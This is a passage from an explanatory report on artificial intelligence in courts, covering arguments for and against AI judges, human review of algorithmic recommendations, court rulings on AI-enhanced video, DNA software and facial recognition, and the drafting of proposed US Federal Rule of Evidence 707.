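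Volokh admits the mismatch but thinks judges have the same problem. He argues that people often can't tell why they believed a witness, and then offer explanations they hope will persuade. The judges in the war crimes experiment, who never mentioned the defendant's character, support his point. They also show why the mismatch matters, because an appeal court that corrected their reading of the precedent would not have addressed what really influenced their decision.

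Researchers can test what influences a program's decision by giving it the same case twice with one fact changed, such as a witness's race, and seeing whether the result changes. Volokh proposes this test and notes that nobody can reliably run it on a human judge. The test detects only the influences that someone thinks to check, but better testing could answer much of the objection to a machine's reasons. Testing the model would not help if a judge reached her decision on one ground and signed reasons the model had written on another.

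### The person who punishes

Sonali Chakravarti, a professor of government who studies juries, argues that punishment requires human doubt. A guilty verdict may inflict pain on an innocent person, so whoever gives it must take responsibility for that possibility. This means asking what kind of doubt remains, and whether it calls for more discussion or shows that the evidence is too weak. She argues that an AI tool cannot do a juror's job because it measures only how much uncertainty there is.

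She draws on the legal scholar James Whitman's history of reasonable doubt. Medieval Christian jurors feared passing judgment, which they believed belonged to God. Requiring a unanimous verdict let twelve people share the moral burden.

A juror's anguish protects an innocent defendant only if it changes the verdict. If it makes jurors demand stronger evidence, experiments could test whether a program requires equally strong evidence. Many defendants also never face a jury. Loomis pleaded guilty, and a judge alone sentenced him. But part of Chakravarti's argument does not depend on accuracy. She thinks people should have to accept responsibility when a state imprisons someone in the public's name.

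In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that those who judge must be human. In a democracy, people govern themselves, so those who judge should be open to judgment under the same process. A program cannot become a defendant, as a juror could, so its verdict is not an act of self-rule, however accurate it is. They would accept robot judges once there are robot defendants. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that this shared vulnerability to judgment makes mercy easier, and that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle.

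Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves other ends, which courts might also achieve with AI judges. If the aim is to stop judges from imposing penalties they would find intolerable themselves, a panel of citizens, any of whom could be prosecuted, might set limits on the sentences a program may impose. Role reversal can also be unlikely in practice with human judges, since a well-paid judge will probably never stand trial for stealing food. But if the aim is for citizens to judge one another, AI judges cannot achieve it. The disagreement is about whether self-government includes applying the law as well as making it.

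Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, objects to replacing judges with AI on two grounds, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* (2026). He argues that judging requires empathy and a moral and emotional response, which AI lacks. He also says that courts depend on public confidence, and that people will be less willing to accept losing a case if a machine decides it rather than a human.

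Volokh answers the point about empathy by distinguishing compassionate judges from compassionate judgments. He argues that if experts picked the most compassionate decision without knowing who wrote each one, they might pick a program's. On confidence, he concedes that public refusal to accept AI judges might be reason enough to reject them. But he expects attitudes to change, as they did towards in vitro fertilisation, which 26 per cent of Americans approved of in a 1969 poll and 60 per cent in 1978. The comparison is imperfect because defendants don't choose to be in court the way couples choose fertility treatment.

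Pakistan's Supreme Court made a point like Sumption's in a 2025 ruling that Satterthwaite quotes. It traced the legitimacy of courts to the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened, understood and acted with conscience". People might still believe this of a judge who signs drafts without reading them, but they would be wrong.

### Judging the judge by the results

Volokh would allow an AI judge if its work were good enough. He argues that courts exist to produce sound decisions, and that experts can recognise a sound legal decision by reading it. If they find a program's opinions at least as convincing as an average judge's, rejecting the program makes justice slower and more expensive without making it better.

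Volokh proposes a blind competition. A program and about ten average judges would each write opinions in the same ten cases, and a panel of about ten experts would rate how well each opinion persuaded them that its result was right. The program would pass if it matched the average, because average judges are the ones it would replace. Courts could start by using it to draft opinions, and let it decide cases once judges consistently adopted its drafts. He accepts that constitutions would probably have to change, and that fact-finding needs a different test.

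That last exception covers a large part of what trial courts do. In the van case, the main question is whether the van hit the shopfront, and a persuasive opinion could still get that wrong.

An average error rate also doesn't show who is harmed by the errors. Suppose a hundred judges would get 500 of 10,000 cases wrong, and so would one program. The judges' errors will be of many kinds, and a litigant can appeal to someone who doesn't share the first judge's blind spots. But the program's errors might nearly all affect one group, such as people whose evidence was translated from a language it handles badly. Engineers could fix that with a single update, but people in that group would keep losing until somebody noticed the pattern. Volokh also warns that one program might hear all the cases in a jurisdiction, so someone could gain far more by hacking it than by bribing a judge.

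Predictability is another argument for AI judges. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a new republic in which elected humans write the laws and a language model, "Judge.AI", applies them. People could ask it for an advisory opinion before they act. He thinks textualists, who hold that judges should follow the words of a law, must welcome this if they are consistent. The shopkeeper could benefit from learning in advance whether a new awning was legal. But the model could answer only on the facts she gave it, and many disputes are about what the facts were.

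### Is there a right to a human decision?

The law professor Aziz Huq doubts that there should be a right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he observes that European law has embraced the idea and American law is moving towards it, but no jurisdiction has defined it precisely. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he examined the possible justifications for the right, found each inadequate, and suggested a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

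A right to a human decision is hard to justify by saying that human decisions are more accurate or better explained, because the law could guarantee accuracy and explanations directly, and a machine might one day provide both. If human decisions are instead valuable in themselves, supporters of the right must explain what a defendant gains from one that is no better than a machine's, or even worse. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) considers aims from accuracy to dignity and concludes that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to protect people's agency by more than keeping a human in the loop.

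Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, like Chakravarti, can answer the dilemma by denying that the benefit must go to the defendant. All three hold that the public also has a stake in who punishes on its behalf.

Huq's alternative, a right to better decisions, would also be hard to enforce. A defendant may struggle to prove that no human read his file, but it is harder still to prove that another method would have decided his case better. Error rates across thousands of cases can show which method is better overall, so the right may work best as a duty on governments to test the methods they use.

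### Delay, cost and human inconsistency

A right to a human judge is worth little to someone who never gets a decision. India has about 56.4 million pending cases and roughly 15 judges per million people, according to figures Chandrachud cited. A district judge there handles about 2,200 cases on average. If she cleared them all in one year, sitting six hours a day for 250 days, she would have 41 minutes for each. Satterthwaite reports that Brazil has more than 80 million cases awaiting judgment, and that many people there think a tool that speeds up decisions is worth its risks. The right to a fair trial also includes a hearing without unreasonable delay, so defenders of human judges have to treat speed as part of fairness.

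The best reply is that courts can save time without delegating decisions. Chandrachud thinks Indian courts lose most of their time to dull work, such as transcription, translation, listing cases and checking filings for defects, all of which AI could help with. India could also appoint more judges. In 1987, its Law Commission recommended 50 per million people, more than three times the present number. But governments still haven't followed that advice, so it doesn't help people with cases in court today.

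A similar argument is that a single program could treat similar cases alike, while human judges sometimes treat them differently, as the study of Beijing sentences found. Solove and Matsumi object in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023) that arguments based on human failings oversimplify how both people and machines decide, and that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

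### When the human only signs

Most of the rules in earlier sections compromise by letting AI help while a human decides. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules can make matters worse. People are often bad at spotting an algorithm's mistakes. If a rule assumes that reviewers will catch these mistakes, an agency can use the promise of human review to justify a tool it should have rejected.

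A plan for unemployment benefit appeals in Nevada shows how little human review an AI recommendation may get. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a tool that would read hearing transcripts and documents, analyse the claim, and recommend approving, denying or modifying it. A human referee who agreed would only have to sign the decision. If she disagreed, she would have to revise it, and the state's employment department would investigate the discrepancy. The plan aimed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

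If such a ruling turned out to be wrong, the referee's name would be on it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, a 2019 article on automated systems, Madeleine Clare Elish compares a person in this position to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside. A human operator can absorb the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, while the agency and the software company escape much of the criticism.

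Green's warning does not apply to every reviewer. The bail judge in Dane County often departed from his tool's recommendations, apparently with good reason. But he already knew how to decide bail, and the tool gave him a few ratings to consider rather than a finished ruling to sign.

### Four conditions for real responsibility

It is fair to blame a judge for a wrong decision only if she could have noticed the mistake and changed the result. She therefore needs enough time and information to notice it, and the authority to depart from the AI tool. Other people also need a record to be able to tell what she did.

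The judge must have enough time to examine whatever the result depends on, even if, as Satterthwaite points out, that uses up the time the tool was meant to save. The tool can still save a lot of time if its answer is easy to check, such as whether a number plate matches a photograph. In a contested case, checking usually means reading the file, so a court that reports huge time savings in such cases should find out whether its judges still read it.

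The judge needs the original evidence as well as the tool's summary, and she needs to know how often the tool errs in that kind of case. For a risk score, she also needs to know how much the score depends on facts she has already considered. The judge in Loomis's case could not find this out.

**Authority to depart.** A judge's formal power to overrule the tool is not enough if using that power creates extra work or harms her career. Satterthwaite warns of reprisals against judges who depart from recommendations. A court could reduce the pressure by requiring judges to give the same explanation whether they agree or disagree with the tool. Nevada's plan would have investigated only the cases in which they disagreed.

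Chandrachud wants courts to record each use of AI. A useful record would include the tool's output, the judge's changes and her reasons for them, and ideally the view she formed before she saw the output. The parties and the appeal court should be able to read it, but the judge's superiors should not use it to rate her, because that would discourage her from disagreeing with the tool.

A judge who has all four may still trust the tool too much. A court could measure this by giving its judges practice files with planted errors. Suppose the tool gets 10 per cent of cases wrong and judges catch three in ten of those errors. Their review would reduce the error rate to 7 per cent, provided they did not overturn any correct answers. That reduction may be worthwhile, but it is much smaller than most people would expect when a judge signs the decision.

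### What a better model would change

| Objection to an AI judge | Could a better model answer it? |
|---|---|
| It invents law or misreads evidence | Yes, if independent tests show that it rarely does |
| Its decisions lack compassion | Yes, if only the result matters; no, if mercy must come from a person |
| Its reasons don't match what produced the result | Partly, with better ways to test and inspect it |
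| People won't accept its decisions | Perhaps, though trust also depends on habit and experience |
| A government or company controls it | No, because the answer depends on who runs it |
| Nobody has sworn an oath or can face discipline | No |
| Nobody takes responsibility for punishing | No |
| It could never be the defendant | No |

The objections that a better model wouldn't resolve don't apply equally to every case. The last two matter most when a court condemns and punishes someone, and much less when it decides who pays for a broken window.

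### A parking fine and a prison sentence

Suppose a city's camera photographs the shopkeeper's car in a loading bay, and a program sends her a €60 fine. She objects that a delivery had hidden the sign. Paying a judge to hear every such objection could cost more than the fines bring in, so the cost argument for letting a program decide is strong here. The moral arguments for a human decision are weak, because a parking fine hardly condemns anyone, and the judges who might hear her appeal can be fined for parking too.

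The city could let the program issue the fine and answer her first objection, as long as she could then take the case to a human at no charge. European human rights law already allows officials to do something similar. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), a case about a motoring offence, the European Court of Human Rights held that officials may impose minor penalties if the person can then go before a tribunal that meets Article 6. Satterthwaite's concern about small claims still applies, since €60 may be a week's food for somebody else, and people with little money or time are less likely to appeal. The city should therefore also check a random sample of unchallenged fines, since a misread sign may have led the program to fine everyone who parked there.

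Suppose a court must decide whether to imprison a man for theft, and a program recommends fourteen months. Fourteen months of his life matter far more than a few hours of a judge's time, so saving those hours is a poor reason for a judge not to consider the case herself. All the objections that would remain even with a better model apply here. All four conditions should be fully met, and the judge should form her own view of the sentence before she sees the program's recommendation.

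Delay can also deprive people of their liberty. About a third of the world's prisoners are in pretrial detention, according to Satterthwaite. Citizens' Gavel, a Nigerian organisation, is trying to cut the time between arrest and release from months to days. Its tool reads a paper case file and gives prosecutors a quick legal opinion on whether the detainee could be released. A mistake by the tool could still endanger a victim or leave someone in custody, but the tool does not convict or punish anybody.

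The man might prefer that the program sentence him, perhaps because it had been more lenient in cases like his. If the right to a human judge exists only for his protection, there is a case for letting him give it up, as parties to an arbitration give up their right to a trial. On Chakravarti's view, he can't give it up, because people must take responsibility for the punishments they impose and the man being punished can't excuse them from it.

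## AI and forensic software in criminal trials

Loomis could not make the court test his secret risk score under *Daubert*, because the evidence rules do not apply at sentencing. They do apply at trial, where prosecutors and defendants now offer software output as evidence. In judging this evidence, courts have had to decide whose acceptance of the software counts and how much of the software the other side may inspect.

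### Enhanced video in State v. Puloka

Joshua Puloka faced three counts of murder after a 2021 shooting outside a Seattle bar. A bystander filmed about ten seconds of it on an iPhone, and the jury was already going to see that clip. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* explains that the defence also wanted to show the jury a clearer version, because its expert considered the original blurry and low-resolution. The expert made the new version with Topaz Video AI and Adobe Premiere Pro, according to Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels*.

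A digital frame is a grid of coloured dots, or pixels. Doubling its width and height gives four pixels for every one the camera recorded, so software has to supply three-quarters of the new picture. An older method fills in the new pixels by averaging their neighbours, which makes the picture bigger but no sharper. An AI model adds the kind of detail that usually matched similar blurry areas in its training pictures, and it may also replace recorded pixels.

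But many different scenes can produce the same blur. A smudged character on the van's number plate might be a 3, an 8 or a B, and the model draws one of them clearly without marking it as a guess. In an article excerpted in the May meeting papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney warn that the model's image can look as photographic as the original and still be worse evidence of what happened.

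Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the video enhanced with Topaz on 29 March 2024, after a hearing under the *Frye* test of general acceptance. Although film-makers use Topaz widely, the judge held that the relevant community was forensic video analysts, who had not accepted it, according to Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?*. This makes sense, since a picture convincing enough for a film may not show what was in front of the camera, which is what an analyst wants to know.

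Bloomberg Law's *Judge's AI Video Rejection Evokes Broader Tech Evidence Issues* reports that nobody had validated or peer reviewed the model. The judge wrote, according to Gizmodo, that the model used "opaque methods" to show what it "thinks" should be there, and he feared that it would muddle the eyewitness testimony.

The ruling did not establish whether the added detail was wrong. Researchers could test the accuracy of enhancement by filming scenes with a good camera, degrading the footage, enhancing it and comparing the result with the original. Feigenson and Carney think independent tests could make up for a model that nobody can fully explain, but in 2025 they knew of no tests of generative AI that would satisfy *Daubert*.

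### From a mixed DNA sample to a likelihood ratio

DNA software also fills gaps in poor data, but it reports probabilities instead of a finished picture. Forensic laboratories compare DNA at specific places called loci. At each locus, a person has two variants, or alleles, one from each parent, which appear as peaks on a chart. A clean sample from one person shows at most two peaks per locus, so an analyst can compare it directly with a suspect's profile.

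Mixtures are harder to interpret. Suppose a swab holds DNA from two people, and the chart shows alleles 12, 14 and 15 at one locus. Two people could have those three alleles between them in six ways. If one person has 12 and 14, for example, the other might have two copies of 15, or might have 14 and 15. In a tiny sample, an allele may also fail to appear, a stray fragment may add one, and the copying process may leave false peaks beside the real ones.

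Analysts traditionally ignored any peak below a set height. Probabilistic genotyping software uses the small peaks as well. DiFiore (2022), in *People v Wakefield*, describes how one such program, TrueAllele, works. The analyst tells it how many contributors to assume. It then tries out a great many explanations of the chart, returning more often to those that fit the data well, and from this it calculates a probability for each contributor's possible pairs of alleles. Only then does it compare the results with the suspect's profile and produce a likelihood ratio:

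likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the data if an unrelated person contributed instead

A ratio of 1,000 does not mean a 99.9 per cent chance that the DNA is the suspect's. That chance also depends on the other evidence:

odds after the DNA evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it

Suppose 10,000 other people in a town could equally well have left the DNA, so the odds that it came from the suspect start at 1 to 10,000. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises those odds to 1 to 10, or about a 9 per cent chance. In a simple case, about one unrelated person in 1,000 would fit the sample as well as the suspect does, or about ten in the town. If other evidence had already made the odds even, the same ratio would raise them to 1,000 to 1.

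Courts' own wording can encourage readers to mistake a likelihood ratio for the odds on who left the DNA. DiFiore, then New York's chief judge, wrote that it was 5.88 billion times more probable that John Wakefield had contributed to a sample than that an unrelated black person had. The ratio only compares how well those two explanations predict the data, but her sentence, read literally, gives the odds.

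Wakefield was on trial for the 2010 strangling of a man with an amplifier cord. For two of the four samples, the state police laboratory had calculated how many unrelated people each would fail to rule out, but it lacked the data to do this for the other two.

| Sample | State laboratory | TrueAllele's likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Rear of the victim's collar | 1 in 1,088 | 170 quintillion |
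| Front of the collar | No figure | 303 billion |
| Victim's forearm | 1 in 422 | 56.1 million |
| Amplifier cord | No figure | 5.88 billion |

When a program reports a likelihood ratio in the billions, the risk of a mistake matters much more than the starting odds. Suppose a mislabelled swab or a fault in the program gives an innocent suspect a false match once in 10,000 cases. A reported match then justifies a ratio of no more than about 10,000, even if the program's figure is far higher.

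The ratio also does not show how the DNA got there. Wakefield did not deny having been in the victim's home. His expert at trial agreed that Wakefield's DNA was on the collar and the cord, but suggested that it might have got there indirectly.

### Source code and trade secrets: State v. Pickett

On 16 April 2017, police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett and another man after a chase, and found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. Ordinary DNA analysis connected him to the mask. The samples from the gun were too poor for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, the company that makes the TrueAllele software, whose analysis connected him to the gun.

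Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified at a *Frye* hearing. Before questioning him, Pickett's lawyers asked for the program's source code, the instructions its programmers had written. Perlin refused because the code was a trade secret. He said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that competitors would pay for a leaked copy. He also argued that the defence did not need the code, since the company had published its method and let people test the program online, and the program had been through more than thirty validation studies. He estimated that one person would take eight and a half years to read all 170,000 lines of code.

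The company offered a supervised inspection, in which an expert could read the code on camera and take notes by hand, with an automatic $1 million fine for any breach. Pickett's expert, Nathaniel Adams, objected that he could not run the code or email specialists in other fields. The defence instead proposed a protective order, which is a court order limiting who may see material and how they may use it. The order would have kept the code secret, excluded anyone with a stake in competing software, and imposed civil and criminal penalties for violations. The trial judge refused the request for the code.

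In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), three judges of the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision. They held that a defendant who shows a particularised need for the code and related records, such as bug reports and change logs, may have them under a protective order. A trial judge should consider the reasons for the request and any expert support for them, how specific the request is, how to protect the company's property, and anything else particular to the case.

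The court's main point was that a program can be faulty even when its method is sound, because a programmer can make a mistake in turning correct published equations into code. Validation studies run the program on mixtures whose contributors are known, but can miss a fault that affects only unusual samples or appears in a later version. Upturn, a group concerned with justice in technology, told the court that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the prosecution had cited.

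The court responded to the trade secret claim that such protection exists to stop competitors from stealing, and that a protective order can also do this. It had evidence that inspection finds real faults. A court-ordered review of a breathalyser's code had revealed significant errors, and Adams had found that the code of FST, a DNA program used in New York City, did not carry out the methods described in its validation studies.

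The court's third example is disputed. The court said that reviewers had found coding errors in STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, after a court forced the release of its code. The program's developer, STRmix (2021), replied that the briefs in the case made some incorrect statements about it. Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) reports that the prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing in part that it had relied on incorrect information. In a later case over STRmix, the State of New Jersey accused a defence expert of exaggerating what code review had found, and complained that most of the defence's experts had never used the program. All of these critics had a stake in the outcome, but the breathalyser and FST examples still support the court's argument.

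### Confronting the author: People v. Wakefield

The following year, New York's highest court upheld Wakefield's conviction, though he had never seen TrueAllele's code. Prosecutors at his *Frye* hearing in 2014 had relied on about 25 validation studies. Perlin had helped write most of them, but four were independent laboratory studies, including two by the state police. Wakefield called no expert at the hearing. DiFiore held that scientists in the field generally accepted the program, and that the trial court could determine this without the code.

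Judge Jenny Rivera disagreed because the studies came from interested parties and outside reviewers had incomplete information. She still voted to uphold the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming. She also suggested that a court in a later case could order access under a protective order, which the New York Appellate Digest (2022) describes as an open question.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The New York prosecutors did not have the code, and disclosure law at the time did not require them to get it. After they refused Wakefield's request, he never applied to the judge with a showing of particularised need. Pickett did, with a detailed statement from Adams. A defendant who suspects a fault in the software should therefore find an expert early, which is harder for defendants with little money.

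The courts did disagree about whose acceptance *Frye* requires. The New Jersey judges asked whether computer scientists, as well as biologists and statisticians, accepted TrueAllele. DiFiore looked to the forensic science community and treated the question of whether the code worked as intended separately. As in Puloka's case, the choice of community strongly influenced the result.

Wakefield also relied on his Sixth Amendment right to confront the witnesses against him. This right covers testimonial statements, which are broadly those made to help prosecute someone. DiFiore agreed that the TrueAllele report was testimonial, because Cybergenetics had prepared it for the prosecution. Wakefield argued that the source code was therefore the real witness, and that Perlin was only a stand-in who repeated its conclusions. DiFiore rejected this because nobody can cross-examine source code. The analyst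 who had processed the samples and Perlin, who understood the program, had both testified.

That answer is less convincing if the program's author is not in court. Perlin had said that the main obstacle to adopting such methods was teaching analysts enough to testify about them. An analyst who uses the program can explain her settings, but perhaps not how the code treats a faint peak. Even if the author testifies, a lawyer who has not seen the code may not know what to ask. Wakefield made that argument too, but the court held that he had not raised it properly at trial.

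In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors cannot introduce a testimonial forensic report through an expert who took no part in making it. The ruling may bring the analyst who produced the report to court, but it does not establish how well she must understand the software she used.

### What testing can find

Independent testing can show how often a program errs without revealing its code, so it could solve much of the trade secret problem. But the tests must use samples like the one in the case, because a low error rate on two-person DNA mixtures is little evidence that the program will be accurate on a faint mixture from five people.

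The US Justice Department argues that a general validation by an outside body, such as a university, is meaningless because it does not reproduce a particular laboratory's instruments, staff and conditions. It made the argument in a letter about a draft rule on the reliability of machine output, which is included in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. These differences between laboratories are a good reason for each one to run its own tests, but they don't justify doing without outside tests, since a coding error in the program would be in every laboratory's copy.

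Andrea Roth, a law professor who studies machine evidence, told the committee in November 2025 that researchers outside law enforcement should be able to license these programs. The department objected to a proposal that judges consider whether such licences exist, because doing so would count against government software that officials cannot share.

Testing matters even more for systems that learn from data. People wrote TrueAllele's rules, so other people can read them and look for mistakes. A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on numbers set during training, and its source code reveals little about them. In an article the committee also excerpts, Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito describe a system that learned to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background of the husky pictures. A reviewer would find no rule about snow in the code, but could discover the flaw by showing the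 system a picture of a husky indoors.

A court may refuse to let a defendant inspect a machine if no evidence supports his suspicions about it. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a defendant wanted to inspect wiretap equipment because he believed the recordings were fabricated. A federal judge in California refused, reasoning that the government could authenticate the recordings and that the defendant could put his claim to the jury.

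### Witnesses who cannot explain their tools

In 2025, two federal courts ruled on experts who had used AI in civil cases. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, an engineer had asked ChatGPT to confirm his conclusion that a splitting maul was badly designed. The court let him testify because he had already reached that conclusion from decades of experience and his own analysis. In *Jackson v. NuVasive*, the court excluded an expert's calculation of patent damages because he could not explain how one AI tool produced its scores and had given another tool's factors equal weight without a reason.

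The same rule on experts applies in federal criminal trials, but it can't require expert witnesses to understand how every machine they rely on works. The Justice Department points out that doctors interpret MRI scans without being able to explain how a scanner works. However, a court has some assurance about the scanner because doctors have long used it widely, which isn't true of a new matching program.

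A prosecutor may also present a program's output without calling an expert. Nicole Owens, who heads the federal defenders' office in Idaho, told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules in January 2026 that this already happens. Her examples are tools that recognise patterns, calculate probable matches, classify material, and enhance or interpret sound and images. She says that officers and case agents often introduce the results but can't explain the analysis. The American Civil Liberties Union describes officers who vouch for a tool by testifying that they used it as they were trained to.

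The Justice Department argued that few reported cases show such a problem. Owens replied that trial judges often rule on these objections without a written opinion. That is plausible, but she names no cases, so her letter does not show how common the practice is.

### Facial recognition as a lead

Some software influences a prosecution without its output reaching the jury. A facial recognition program turns the face in a surveillance image into a set of numbers, compares them with those for stored photographs and returns the closest matches. An analyst may choose one, and detectives may then show a witness that person's photograph among several others. If the witness picks that person, prosecutors can present the identification at trial without mentioning the software.

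Admissibility rules control only what the trier of fact may consider, so they do not cover a match that police use as a lead. Police can follow the match just as they can follow an anonymous tip that no court would admit. Since nobody offers the match as proof of guilt, nobody has to show that the program is reliable.

The match can still weaken the evidence the jury does hear. If the culprit is not in the database, the program may return an innocent person who looks like him. A witness may then choose that person because of the same resemblance, so the identification does not independently confirm the match. If detectives had instead found a suspect through a partial number plate, his resemblance to the culprit would be much stronger evidence against him.

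In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), New Jersey's appeal court extended the reasoning in Pickett's case to a facial recognition search. New York City police had used the search to identify Francisco Arteaga as a possible match for a robber in New Jersey, and witnesses had then picked out his photograph. The court ordered prosecutors to give the defence information about the technology behind the match. This kind of information can help a defendant even if the jury never hears about the search. A list of the other candidates might point to another suspect, and the defence might learn that an analyst had edited the image used in the search.

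A defendant can ask for this only if he knows the search took place. If the police report records that a witness chose the defendant's photograph but not how detectives came to include it, his lawyer has no reason to ask about facial recognition.

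## Proposed US Rule 707 on evidence produced by AI

Draft Rule 707 would apply the reliability requirements for expert testimony to AI output that a party offers without an expert. Police often use a facial recognition match only as a lead, but prosecutors can also offer one at trial to prove who committed a crime. As an example of the problem behind the rule, Furman describes prosecutors presenting a match through the employee who ran the search. She can testify about which picture she uploaded and which one came back, but may not know how the program compares faces. Furman's committee published a first version of the rule in 2025 and rewrote it in May 2026. The rule had not been adopted as of early December.

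### Output without an expert

If an economist uses a machine-learning model to estimate a company's losses, Rule 702 requires the judge to examine the model along with the rest of the economist's method. But the company might offer the model's estimate without the economist. It could authenticate the output through the office worker who typed in the figures, or with a written certificate under Rule 902(13), but neither would show that the model estimates losses accurately.

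In his May 2025 report, Furman listed three kinds of evidence that could reach a jury this way: an analysis of stock trading patterns, offered to prove causation; a comparison of digital data to determine whether two works are substantially similar in a copyright case; and an assessment of a program's complexity, offered to show that someone probably misappropriated code. A person who gave any of these opinions in court would normally have to qualify as an expert, so a party whose expert might fail the Rule 702 test has a reason not to call her.

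The opponent can already object under existing rules. Rule 701 bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions based on technical or other specialised knowledge, and Rule 403 lets the judge exclude evidence that would mislead the jury. But the office worker can reply that she is only handing over a printout, not giving an opinion. Andrea Roth told the committee in May 2026 that a judge could currently admit a program's analysis of a phone through an ordinary witness without scrutinising it under Rule 702.

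The committee considered amending Rule 702 but decided against it. That rule had been amended only in 2023, and it covers experts of every kind, so a special provision about machines would have been out of place and hard to draft.

### Votes, comments and a postponement

Furman's committee drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, and the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure, known as the Standing Committee, decides whether to publish them for comment. The final text then needs approval from the Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference (the federal courts' policy-making body) and the Supreme Court. It takes effect unless Congress intervenes.

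Furman's committee voted 8–1 on 2 May 2025 to recommend publishing Rule 707. The Justice Department, which has a seat on the committee, cast the vote against. The Standing Committee approved publication on 10 June, and the public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Furman had stressed that publication created no presumption in favour of the rule. The committee wanted to find out whether courts needed the rule and which machines it should cover.

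The committee held hearings on 15 and 29 January 2026. It received 59 written comments by the deadline, of which 3 supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) puts the total at more than 70. The near-even split gave the committee little reason to approve the text unchanged, but it is a poor measure of what lawyers in general think of the rule, because commenters chose to write in and some wrote for large organisations.

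On 7 May 2026, the members preferred a rewritten version of the rule. At the suggestion of James Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee, they agreed unanimously to discuss it further in the autumn with technical experts and practising lawyers. Because the changes were substantial, the new version would need another round of public comment before adoption.

That decision delayed any rule by at least a year. Furman told the meeting that a rule published in summer 2026 could not take effect before 1 December 2028. On the same schedule, a rule published in summer 2027 could not take effect before December 2029. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away, and suggested that the wait might reveal whether the problem was big enough to need a rule.

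### The 2025 text and the 2026 redraft

The 2025 text covered machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. A judge could admit this evidence only if it met the four requirements in Rule 702(a) to (d). The redraft keeps that structure but changes most of the details.

| | Text published in August 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
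|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" evidence | A product of "artificial intelligence" |
| Requirements | Refers to Rule 702(a) to (d) | Writes out the same four requirements |
| Expert for the judge | No separate provision | Ordinarily required; other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice to the other side | Mentioned only in the committee's note | A condition of admission |
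| Exemptions | Simple scientific instruments; under the note, also output open to judicial notice | Facts open to judicial notice |
| Definition | None | The definition of AI in the 2020 federal statute |

The committee dropped "machine-generated" because commenters thought it could cover emails, faxes and plain copies of a phone's contents. The change also removed most of the need to exempt simple instruments, a category many commenters found vague. The 2025 note's examples were an electronic scale and a mercury thermometer, which isn't AI and so wouldn't need an exemption under the new wording.

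The committee had three versions to choose from, which differed in when they required an expert. The first always required an expert to show the judge that the evidence was reliable. The second, which the members preferred, usually required an expert but allowed the judge to accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies. The third also required an expert to testify at trial, so that the opponent could cross-examine someone. That version would have made Rule 707 almost redundant, because Rule 702 already applies once an expert testifies.

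Under the version the committee chose, the proponent must "provide" an expert. Roth took this to mean that the expert need not always testify in person, since judges already accept experts' written statements when deciding whether evidence is reliable. She also asked for a good-cause exception to the notice requirement, because a party may discover only during the trial that it needs an expert.

The redraft of Rule 707 omits the "more likely than not" standard that Rule 702 has included since 2023. It says only that the proponent "must establish" its requirements. The committee's note supplies the standard, and so would a separate amendment to Rule 104(a) that is open for comment. The omission could still matter, because if that amendment failed, the text of Rule 707 would have the same gap that the committee had to repair in Rule 702.

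### What a judge would examine

According to the committee's note, a judge applying the four requirements to a machine might consider whether its training data are representative enough of the people or things in the case. For example, a face-matching program trained mostly on pictures of young adults might have an excellent average score but still be unreliable for a 70-year-old suspect.

The judge would also consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, and whether its testers were independent of the developer. Courts faced the same issues with DNA software, where success on simple mixtures proves little about complicated ones. The note also warns about "function creep", the use of a tool for a purpose its makers did not intend.

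Another factor is what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit its output. This is likely to be a problem with online services, because a company may replace its model between the day a party uses it and the day of the hearing, and a language model can give different answers to the same question. A party that saved only the answer it liked could not show how often the model gave that answer.

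Finally, the opponent should have received enough information about how and why the system works, comparable to what it would get about a human expert's opinion. In federal civil cases, an expert hired for the case must normally provide a report giving her reasons and data. A printout comes with no such report unless the proponent or developer supplies one.

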